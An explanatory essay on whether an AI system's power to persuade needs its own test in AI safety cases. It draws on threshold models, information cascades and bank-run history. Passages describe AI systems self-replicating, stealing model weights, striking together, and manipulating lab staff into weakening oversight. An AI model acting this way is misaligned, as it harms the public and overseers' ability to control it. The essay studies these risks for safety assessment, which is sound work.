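# Catastrophic harm through the ordinary actions of many persuaded people

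## The claim that persuaded people need special means

Many of the largest economic and political harms arise when large numbers of people take ordinary actions, such as withdrawing savings, selling shares, joining a crowd, voting or staying home from work. Often some of them act because someone persuaded them to. Researchers and companies that assess the dangers of AI therefore have to decide whether an AI system's ability to persuade is a danger in its own right or only adds to dangers they already test for. The answer depends largely on what else a persuaded person needs in order to do serious damage.

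The means a persuaded person needs depend on the act. Suppose an AI system persuades a chemist that a great many people ought to die. He still needs a recipe for a weapon, the materials, somewhere to work and a way to release the product, and if he doesn't know the recipe, the system has to be able to supply it. If the same system instead persuades a depositor that her bank will not last the week, she can move her savings elsewhere in a couple of minutes using only her phone. Her withdrawal does no harm by itself, since banks pay out withdrawals all day, but if enough other depositors do the same at once, the bank fails, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023.

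The chemist needs special means: a skill, tool, material, office or access that most people lack and that the harm requires. The depositor performs an ordinary act, something most adults can do without special skill, equipment, office or access. This is true whether or not the persuader was honest, because a depositor who believed a lie makes the same transfer as one who read the bank's accounts correctly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, a distinction that is important for many other purposes.

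### Safety cases and inability arguments

A company that wants to release a powerful AI system should be able to explain why it thinks the system is safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to catastrophic risk from AI. In this version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use stays below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%.

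The simplest safety cases use an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues compare this to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

The developer first names the outcomes it cannot accept. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, then lists the strategies by which the system, or someone using it, could cause those outcomes. Testing directly whether a system can build a bioweapon would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training (on human demonstrations of the task, for example) that can bring out abilities the system would not otherwise show. The developer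 must also argue that the system will stay this incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as good at thinking up harmful strategies as the users and the system itself.

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a table of three strategies:

- A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for a bioweapon. The proxy task is a set of questions about bioweapon development, on which the system would have to score above 50%.
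- An AI system survives and copies itself on the internet, earning money until it has acquired destructive power. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.
- An AI system breaks into a laboratory's servers and steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a more powerful system. The proxy task is to spot flaws in the way a network checks who is logging in.

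Clymer and colleagues' table does not include mass persuasion, but they label the table as illustrative, so little follows from the omission alone. Elsewhere they discuss a related scenario, in which AI systems that run hospitals, electric grids or food supply could go on strike together, but this would not require persuading human workers.

The omission shows where an inability argument is weakest. If a strategy is missing from the list, nobody designs a proxy task for it, and the system can fail every proxy task while one route to catastrophe remains unexamined. Clymer and colleagues concede that "Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors", which is why the argument needs its last step, about how good the red team is. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They treat the adequacy of the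 overall list as a claim that needs its own support. A developer has to show that it has found all the major areas of risk, and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. They expect developers to rely on outside assessors for this.

For cyber risk, Goemans and colleagues also say that a developer should choose what to test by looking for the easiest routes to harm, the ones that take the least sophisticated capabilities, because a system that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder. If the same rule applied to harm through persuaded people, the developer would test the depositor's case before the chemist's.

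Inability arguments will not last, because systems improve. Clymer and colleagues rate them weak on scalability, meaning that they stop working for very capable systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an inability component in its safety case but expects to remove it from any future version. Developers are likely to turn next to control arguments, which hold that a system cannot cause a catastrophe under restrictions such as monitoring. These arguments also begin with a red team's list of strategies, so the problem with the list remains.

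### From the means claim to the coverage claim

A developer might leave mass persuasion off the list by oversight or for a reason. The reason would have to be roughly the numbered argument below, which is a reconstruction because nobody seems to have published it in this form.

1. An AI system that works through persuaded people does harm only by way of what those people do.
2. Every catastrophe brought about through persuaded people requires special means. (This is the means claim.)
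3. Persuading someone does not give that person special means, so the AI system has to supply them, for example as a weapon recipe or a working cyberattack.
4. Developers already test whether a system can supply them.
5. So an AI able to cause a catastrophe through persuaded people would already fail a test for another dangerous capability, such as weapons or cyber. (This is the coverage claim.)
6. A system that passes the existing tests therefore needs no separate test of persuasion.

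To "fail" a test in this sense is to show the dangerous ability, which means succeeding at the proxy task.

Part of this reasoning appears in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), which proposed a list of capabilities that should trigger strong safeguards. Karnofsky left some candidates off because another item on the list would serve as a good proxy or early warning, which is the same pattern as the coverage claim. He did not apply this reasoning to persuasion, which has its own entry, triggered by a dramatic rise in the number of people who change their views or take some specific action per dollar spent.

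Writers who describe catastrophe through persuasion often have special means in mind. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites earlier work by Sotala on how an AI could do catastrophic damage by manipulating a few individuals, if they hold positions of power, and adds that the danger grows when manipulation is combined with cyber or biological capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly says that a superhuman persuader would have the most influence where power is heavily concentrated. These are the closest published statements to the claim that persuaded people need special means, but they are much weaker, because they describe some routes to catastrophe that involve such means without saying that every route does.

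The powerful individual also exposes a gap in the third step, because an AI system need not supply special means if it can persuade someone who already has them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a version of this objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model without stealth could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers answered that such a model could still manipulate laboratory employees into weakening oversight, and that it would not need to hide its intentions if the people around it supported them. This example is consistent with the means claim, because an employee who controls oversight has access that most people lack. But it counts against the coverage claim, because it requires neither a weapon recipe nor a cyberattack.

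The coverage claim could also hold even if the means claim is false. Suppose a million frightened depositors can cause a catastrophe with their phones. Reaching them might still require a great many hijacked accounts, and hijacking accounts is a cyber capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the coverage claim would hold reliably in such cases. It traces misinformation risks to general or "foundational" capabilities, unlike the other dangerous capabilities it covers. If persuasiveness comes from fluent writing and broad knowledge, a test of virology or software exploits might not detect it.

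A developer who meets a counterexample to the means claim might make the weaker claim that nearly every such catastrophe requires special means. How much this helps depends on the level of risk the safety case has to rule out. In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the limit is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. "Nearly every" is too vague to show that the risk is below that limit, so someone has to estimate how probable the exceptions are.

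### How large a harm counts as a catastrophe

Whether a bank run can refute the means claim depends partly on how much damage counts as a catastrophe, and published thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars or thousands of deaths as examples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for the most serious risks, sets a far higher threshold for "severe harm", while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a far lower one.

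A hypothetical bank fails after a run. Its shareholders, creditors and deposit insurer lose a combined $20 billion, and nobody dies.

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Money | Does the $20 billion failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion, from a single incident | Yes |
| Clymer and colleagues | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars | Yes |
| Karnofsky | None given | More than $10 billion if the likelihood is substantial; more than $100 billion if it is only nontrivial | Only at the lower figure |
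| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Buhl and colleagues | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not on money alone |

The same failure is therefore twenty times the size of one of OpenAI's thresholds and at most a tenth the size of the other. The company acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who says that a bank run is or isn't catastrophic needs to specify which threshold they are using.

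Some of the wording matters as much as the numbers. A bank run that lasts two days is plausibly a "single incident", but a disease that returns over several years because parents refuse a vaccine may not be. Buhl and colleagues also count serious disruption of the social and political order, which would include some events that kill few people and destroy little property. Karnofsky thought the harm from systematic manipulation of an election could be large enough to belong on his list, but he found it hard to quantify.

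### Four tests for a counterexample

A persuasive message can precede a large harm without causing it. Clymer and colleagues say that AI systems cause a catastrophe if it occurs and would have been unlikely to occur without the systems' direct involvement. Suppose a badly run bank has a 70% chance of failing this month, an AI system spreads alarm among its depositors, the chance rises to 95%, and the bank fails. The failure was likely anyway, so by this definition the AI did not cause it. If the same campaign had raised a sound bank's chance of failure from 2% to 60%, and that bank had failed, the AI would have caused it. OpenAI's 2026 framework is looser, requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, and the increase of 25 percentage points in the first case might well qualify.

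A full counterexample to the reasoning above must meet four conditions: ordinary actions were enough to cause the harm, the harm was catastrophic, it would not have happened without persuasion, and no other tested capability was needed.

The condition that ordinary acts suffice excludes the chemist, and also the official or laboratory employee who already has access. It also excludes cases where ordinary acts only enable someone with special means to do the harm, as when voters put a general in office and the general's army does the killing. A target's existing weakness does not count as special means. A bank that cannot pay all its depositors at once was already fragile before anyone tried to persuade them, so neither the persuader nor the depositors need special means to make it so.

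Requiring catastrophic harm excludes a bank run that closes one small branch network, a boycott that hurts a company's results for one quarter, and any larger event that still falls below the chosen threshold.

A case counts only if persuasion made the difference. This excludes the badly run bank, as well as panics in which people respond independently to the same bad news and would have done so even if nobody had urged them on. For events that happened before AI systems could take part, the same question applies to a human persuader or a rumour instead of an AI.

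A case qualifies only if the persuader needed no other capability that developers test for. This excludes a campaign that works only because the persuader broke into a bank's systems or hijacked a news agency's account, since a cybersecurity test should have given warning. The exclusions therefore depend on which capabilities developers test. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while other developers and some laws use different lists.

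Any case that passes the first three tests refutes the means claim, even if every persuader was human. The coverage claim is harder to refute because it is about what AI systems' test results would show. Even if a campaign needed no hacking, a developer could reply that capabilities tend to rise together, so any system persuasive enough to run the campaign would in practice also be good enough at hacking to fail the cyber test. This may be true of some systems, but the evidence for it would have to come from measuring how persuasion and hacking ability correlate in real models, not from the means claim.

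## How many small acts add up to a large harm

A single ordinary act does almost no damage. Whether many such acts can cause a catastrophe depends on how the damage grows as more people act, and on how many of those people a persuader has to convince personally.

In some cases, harm grows in proportion to the number of people who act. If each member of a mob assaults a different person, a thousand attackers injure a thousand people. If each attacker killed one person, a persuader would have to convince thousands of people to kill to reach the death toll that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of a catastrophe.

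In other cases the harm jumps when the number of people acting reaches a fixed level. In a two-way race, going from 49.9% of the vote to 50.1% turns a loss into a win. A telephone network that can carry 10,000 calls at once works normally up to that number and then starts turning callers away. How much persuasion it takes to cause the jump depends on how close the number of people acting already was to that level. A campaign that moves 1% of voters can decide a close election but not a landslide.

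Harm can also grow through feedback, when each act gives other people a reason to act. Someone who would never throw the first stone at the police may throw the fiftieth, because by then the police are unlikely to arrest him. Feedback affects how many people act, so it can combine with proportional growth, as in a riot where each new rioter breaks another window, or with a jump, as in a bank run that draws in depositors until the bank has no cash left. Feedback matters most for the means claim because a persuader can cause a very large number of acts by convincing only enough people to set off the rest.

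### Granovetter's threshold model

The standard account of this feedback is the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of other people who must act before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In a riot, an instigator has a threshold of zero and will act alone, while a cautious citizen might wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined.

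Granovetter imagines 100 people standing in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. There is now one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

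If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by only 0.01, yet Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

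Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be taking part in the next period. So r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and participation stops growing when it reaches a level where F(r) = r.

A crowd with exactly one person at every threshold is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. A wider spread puts more people at the very low end, and eventually enough people join early to reach the thresholds of the large group in the middle. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological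 reason why such a small change in a crowd should have such a large effect.

Chance also affects how many people riot. Granovetter supposes that thresholds across a city run evenly from 0% to 99% and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly.

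These results assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who have a small chance of acting too early or failing to act, with an average error rate of 3%. Each crowd had 100 people, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point. Only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly, but with errors, participation rose to 100% within about 25 steps, or about 10 steps in groups of 1,000. Some crowds that would otherwise have stayed quiet rioted because an error supplied a missing instigator.

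The absence of one person is therefore unlikely to protect a large population. But Macy and Evtushenko's simulations make it harder to show that persuasion made the difference in a given case, because some of these events can start by accident, without a persuader.

### Adding a persuader

Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given. A simple way to add persuasion is to suppose that someone convinces a share p of the population to act regardless of what others do, and that these people are a random selection. Everyone else keeps the same threshold as before. Participation then settles where

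r = p + (1 − p)F(r).

The first term is the people the persuader convinced. The second is the people who join because enough others have.

Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 20% to 80%. If the persuader convinces 19% of the population, nobody else joins, because the lowest threshold is 20%. If the persuader convinces 21%, the people with thresholds between 20% and 21% join. They are one sixtieth of the 79% whom the persuader did not convince, or about 1.3% of the population. Participation rises to 22.3%, which leads more people to join, and each round adds more people than the last.

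| Step | Persuader convinces 19% | Persuader convinces 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 19% | 21% |
| 1 | 19% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 19% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 19% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 19% | 29.3% |
| 8 | 19% | 54.4% |
| 11 | 19% | 100% |

Persuading another 2% of the population raises participation by 81 percentage points. This is true even if the original 19% had their own reasons for acting and the persuader convinced only the other 2%. A persuader with a weak effect can therefore bring about full participation in a population that is already near the tipping point, while one with a much stronger effect can achieve very little elsewhere.

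The average threshold in this example is 50%, but how many people the persuader must convince also depends on how widely the thresholds vary. If they ran evenly from 40% to 60%, the persuader would need to convince more than 40% of the population. If they ran evenly from 0% to 100%, convincing even 1% would eventually bring in everyone.

People respond to how many others they think are acting, which may differ from how many really are. If 19% are convinced and the others have thresholds from 20% to 80%, the tipping point, beyond which more people join without further persuasion, is a little under 23%. If people wrongly came to believe that 25% were acting, everyone with a threshold up to 25% would act. Real participation would rise to almost 26%, and the rest would follow. Counting only the people a persuader directly convinces to act can therefore understate the persuader's effect.

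The equation leaves out several things that could stop the process, including outright refusal, counterargument and action by the authorities. Granovetter notes that the arrival of a large police force halfway through a riot can change the risks of joining. The equation also assumes that everyone can see everyone else and gives everyone equal weight. In one of Granovetter's examples, people count each friend as two strangers, so a man with a threshold of 50% will join a riot of 48 in a crowd of 100 when 15 of his 20 friends there are already rioting. Friendships can also keep people from joining. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships among the 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, most often only one person rioted.

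### Information cascades

In a riot, other people's actions change what a person stands to gain or lose, and can also change what that person believes. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes information cascades, which can form when people treat each other's choices as evidence. In a cascade, it is rational for each person to copy those who went before and ignore their own private information.

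Suppose the people on a street hear that their tap water may be contaminated, and there is initially a 50% chance that it is. Each person tastes the water, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. They then decide, one after another, whether to switch to bottled water. Each can see what the earlier neighbours chose but not what they tasted.

Ann goes first and switches, so everyone can tell that her water tasted bad. If Bob's water also tastes bad, he switches. If it tastes fine, his evidence cancels hers and he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob switches, and Carol's water tastes fine. Ann's evidence cancels Carol's, and Bob's water probably tasted bad too, so Carol switches. She would also have switched if her water had tasted bad, so her choice gives the next neighbour no new information. He is in the same position she was in, so he switches whatever he tastes, and so does everyone after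 him.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, the neighbours on a long street settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one person tasting alone. If they had told each other what they tasted, the neighbours on a long enough street would almost certainly have got it right.

Cascades also break easily, because even after a thousand people have switched, their behaviour rests on what one or two of them tasted. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public announcement slightly less reliable than one person's own evidence can make the next person rely on private judgement again. They also modelled a sequence of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. The thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public announcements, 86% with an average of one announcement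 per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten. However, weak evidence published before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off.

A false alarm that spreads only because people copy each other is therefore unlikely to cause lasting harm if someone credible can check the facts in time. The feedback in a riot is harder to stop. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people conform because it is safer or more profitable, conformity becomes more robust as more people join. In a bank run, a depositor who knows that the original rumour was false may still want to withdraw her money before everyone else does.

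### An experiment with committed minorities

The models show that tipping points could exist, but only an experiment can show that real groups have them. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and they didn't know their group's size.

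Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, people working for them, who pushed a different name and never gave it up. The ten groups formed five pairs, and in each pair confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other.

In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. In the groups with minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them were using it. A minority of 31% converted its whole group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

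This is good evidence that a small change in the number of committed people can transform what a group does, as the threshold model predicts, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage. There were only five pairs, and Centola and colleagues tested no minorities between 21%, the largest that failed, and 25%, the smallest that succeeded. They stress that they do not expect 25% to apply universally. Their model gives a different figure if people remember more or fewer past encounters, and earlier theoretical and observational work had suggested figures from 10% to 40%.

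The setting also made change easy. The participants had no attachment to the old name, and they earned more by switching once enough partners were using the new one. People asked to do something dangerous or wrong would have reasons to resist that nobody has when naming a photograph. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can create more resistance, although in their model a moderate bias towards the old convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to change it.

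The confederates also never wavered, and a persuader could not count on the same from people who had only read a convincing message. In a country with 40 million adults, a quarter is 10 million people, far more than the handful of confederates each group needed.

### Why the tipping point is hard to find in advance

Anyone who knew every personal threshold could calculate the tipping point, but people often have good reasons to hide their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to conceal their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable even when many people would turn against it if they saw others do so. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger may then bring the government down.

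The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 is one of Kuran's examples. According to Kuran, neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah's government to collapse. Its fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from exile. The agencies' role was roughly that of a safety assessor and Khomeini's was that of a persuader, and neither could see how close the tipping point was.

Even people with little reason to lie may not know their own thresholds. A depositor may never have thought about when she would withdraw her savings, and her answer might change with the bank or the week. Granovetter regards thresholds as specific to a situation and hard to measure before people act. He reports one attempt to predict them, in which David Dozier used data on family planning from 18 Korean villages to forecast its adoption in five others. Many of the forecasts were almost perfectly accurate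 when Dozier could explain more than half of the variation in thresholds. But some of the information he used became available only after the women had made their choices.

Similar populations facing the same choices can produce different results. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment with several separate online music markets, in which people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market was only weakly related to its popularity in another.

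This uncertainty makes it hard for a persuader to plan a particular catastrophe, but it is a bigger problem for the assessor. An attempt that convinces 19% of people and then stalls looks like a failure, although it may have been two percentage points from success. A persuader can also try more than once. In another of Granovetter's examples, each crowd that gathers in a city has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, so the chance of at least one large riot in ten gatherings is about 65%. Attempts at persuasion may be less independent than these gatherings, since an early failure can put people on their guard. Still, the persuader needs only one success, so the assessor has to estimate the chance of any success over the whole period that the safety case covers.

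## Bank runs

Banks are especially exposed to this kind of feedback because they borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. A bank may lend a family the price of a house for 25 years, using savings that other customers can withdraw at any time. The bank is solvent as long as its loans and other assets are worth more than it owes. But it can't make the family repay early, and if it has to sell the loan in a hurry, it will probably get less than the loan is worth. A solvent bank can therefore fail within a day if enough depositors want their money at once.

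### A worked example

The standard account of this problem is Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, reprinted in 2000 as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with a small example.

A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank buys 100 assets, each worth $1 if the bank sells it early and $2 if the bank waits. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and the others share whatever is left at the end.

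If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 assets to pay them $1.28 each. The other 68 assets grow to $136, so each of the 75 people who waited gets about $1.81. Depositors who had bought the assets themselves would have received $1 by selling early or $2 by waiting. The bank pays slightly less on average ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but cautious savers prefer it because it pays more to people who unexpectedly need cash.

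The trouble is that the bank has promised $1.28 on demand to 100 people and has only $100 to pay them with. If a share f of the depositors withdraw early, each person who waits receives

2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f).

Waiting is worthwhile only while this is more than $1.28, which is true as long as f is below 0.72/1.28, or 56.25%.

| Early withdrawals | Paid out early | Assets left | Each person who waits gets |
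|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | 68.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | 48.80 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $71.68 | 28.32 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $72.96 | 27.04 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | 10.40 | $0.69 |
| 78 | $99.84 | 0.16 | $0.01 |

A depositor who expects more than 56.25% of the others to withdraw is better off withdrawing too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank pays 78 people in full and has 16 cents left for the other 22. The depositors receive $100 in total, instead of the $168 they would have received if only the 25 had withdrawn early. The bank's assets are sound throughout, and each depositor who runs acts sensibly given what she expects the others to do.

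In this example, all the depositors who can wait have the same threshold, so a few early withdrawals do not set off a chain reaction as they did among Granovetter's rioters. A persuader who worked on depositors one at a time would have to convince 32 of the 75 before anyone else had a reason to follow. A message that everybody sees can start a run much faster, because it changes what each depositor expects the others to do. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly, which could cause a run even if many readers knew it was wrong. To stop the run, the bank has to convince its depositors both that the story is false and that everyone else believes this too.

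### Rumours and real weakness

The Diamond–Dybvig model has two possible outcomes, calm and a run, and does not determine which one will happen. Diamond notes that even sunspots could cause a run if everyone believed they did. This makes it tempting to blame a run on whatever message happened to come before it.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, changed the model so that the prospects of the bank's investments determine whether a run happens. Each depositor has slightly inaccurate private information about those prospects. A depositor who gets bad news about the bank also learns that other depositors have probably had bad news. A run happens if and only if the prospects are below a critical level. That level is higher for banks that promise more to people who withdraw early, so those banks are more prone to runs.

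Suppose we score a bank's condition from 0 to 100, and depositors run whenever the score is below a critical level of 40. At a score of 10, depositors would withdraw whatever the others did. At 35, they withdraw only because they expect others to, and the bank would have survived if they had all kept their money in. Goldstein and Pauzner stress that this second kind of run is still a panic, even though it follows from the bank's condition.

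A lie passes the test of whether persuasion made the difference only if it brings down a bank that scores above 40. If someone spreads a lie about the bank with a score of 35 on the morning of its run, the lie will look like the cause, but the bank would have failed anyway. A convincing lie might bring down a bank above 40 by giving depositors the same impression as real bad news would, but the original model contains no liars, so we can't use it to estimate how often this would work.

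There is limited evidence on how much bank runs are due to banks' weakness and how much to panic. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that Artavanis and colleagues (2019) attributed two-thirds of the withdrawals from a large Greek bank to its worsening condition and the rest to changed expectations about what other depositors would do. A Cato Institute essay argues that theories of panic are based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It cites Barrie Wigmore's argument that depositors in 1933 ran on banks they considered sound because they feared that Franklin Roosevelt would devalue the dollar and wanted to get gold first. On that reading, the 1933 run was a sensible response to an expected policy.

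### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had serious weaknesses before its depositors ran. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how they built up. Deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Rates then rose from 0.25% to 4.5% by the end of 2022, and the bonds lost value. By then, more than 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the $250,000 that federal insurance generally covers for each depositor.

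On 8 March 2023, the bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion from investors. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay, and California's regulator closed it. The two days' requests totaled about 86% of deposits.

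The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on "a textbook case of mismanagement" and on supervisors who had not acted forcefully enough. In Goldstein and Pauzner's terms, the bank may well have been below the critical level before anyone urged depositors to withdraw their money. But several venture capital firms, including Founders Fund, did advise the companies they had invested in to move their money, and depositors on Twitter discussed withdrawing.

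In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Cookson, Fox and colleagues tried to measure Twitter's part in the wider crisis that followed. They collected about 5.4 million tweets about American banks and compared banks that Twitter users had often discussed before the crisis with banks they had mostly ignored. Hourly deposit figures were not readily available, so the researchers used share prices to gauge the pressure on each bank.

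Banks with high Twitter exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run, according to the 2025 revision of the paper. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured deposits. A burst of tweets about a bank predicted a fall in its share price over the following hours. The danger depended on how much attention a bank received, and especially on how widely people shared the tweets about it, but not on whether the wording was negative.

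This is fairly good evidence that social media made the crisis worse, but weaker evidence of deliberate persuasion. Cookson and colleagues found some clear cases of misinformation, but Twitter users were also passing on accurate news about banks in real trouble. Share prices are also an imperfect substitute for withdrawals, since investors can sell a bank's shares for reasons unrelated to its depositors.

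Gam and colleagues looked for the same pattern in calmer times, using quarterly figures for American banks from 2009 to 2022. When a bank's profits fell, it tended to lose "non-core" deposits, which include large balances above the insurance limit. This response was 74% stronger at the third of banks with the most Twitter attention than at the third with the least. Attention made no such difference when profits were better than normal, and had no comparable effect on core deposits, which include most everyday accounts. Twitter seems to have magnified the effect of bad news about banks without doing much harm to healthy ones.

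The depositors at Silicon Valley Bank were also unusual. Moving money from an account is an ordinary act, but most adults don't control a company account with millions of dollars in it. If each customer had held $10,000, 4.2 million of them would have had to request all their money to reach $42 billion. To get the same result at a bank for ordinary households, a persuader would have to reach far more people, and deposit insurance would cover nearly all of them.

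### Runs that began with a rumour

Runs on healthier banks better show what a rumour can do by itself. *Essential Countermeasures for Bank Runs* (Nagaoka and Takemura, 2009) describes one of the clearest examples, a run on the Bank of Saga in Japan. In December 2003, a woman in her twenties sent a groundless email saying that the bank would go bankrupt on the 26th. People forwarded it, and by the evening of the 25th about 200 customers were queuing at the bank's cash machines. Others saw the queue and joined it. Customers withdrew 19 billion yen (roughly $180 million) more that day than on the same day a year earlier, in 32,000 more transactions.

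In 1973, a joke by some high school girls started a run on Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a cooperative bank for small businesses and workers. The joke turned into a rumour that the bank was badly managed, though nobody was trying to persuade anyone to withdraw money. Police later traced the rumour from one conversation to the next and found that the run began five days after the joke. At one branch, customers withdrew 490 million yen in 1,650 transactions. Nagaoka and Takemura report total losses of around 2 billion yen, but that figure more plausibly refers to withdrawals. The run ended when a regional finance official and a Bank of Japan manager jointly vouched for the bank.

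Latvians had a better reason to be nervous in December 2011, because the authorities had just taken over a bank, Latvijas Krajbanka. Finextra's *Swedbank blames social media rumours for Latvian ATM panic* reported that people then spread rumours online about Swedbank, the country's largest bank, claiming that its cash machines in Sweden had shut down and that the head of its Latvian business was under arrest. Demand for cash rose tenfold on Sunday 11 December, and 126 of the bank's 298 machines ran out, according to The Local's *Swedbank hit by 'Twitter-generated' Latvia panic* (2011). Even a regional council moved more than 1 million lats out of the bank, according to The Baltic Times' *Rumors hit Swedbank*.

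Estimates of the total cash withdrawn vary with the period they cover. Finextra gives 15 million lats for the weekend, while *Merry Crisis and a Happy New Fear* (Oborune, 2011) gives more than 36 million lats, or about €50 million. *Don't believe the Swedbank collapse rumors* (Karlsson, 2011) pointed out at the time that Swedbank was profitable and could get as much cash as it needed from its Swedish parent company. The bank refilled the machines, and the panic was over by 14 December, according to *Swedbank to cut jobs in Sweden and the Baltics* (The Baltic Times, 2011).

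The run in Bulgaria in 2014 was much larger. In June, depositors ran on Corporate Commercial Bank after press reports about its main owner, and the central bank took control of it. A week later, anonymous messages warned people that their money was not safe at First Investment Bank either, and its customers withdrew about 800 million leva (€400 million) in a single day. With the European Commission's approval, the government opened a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the banks, and the run stopped. First Investment Bank survived, but Corporate Commercial Bank turned out to have a huge amount of bad loans and never reopened.

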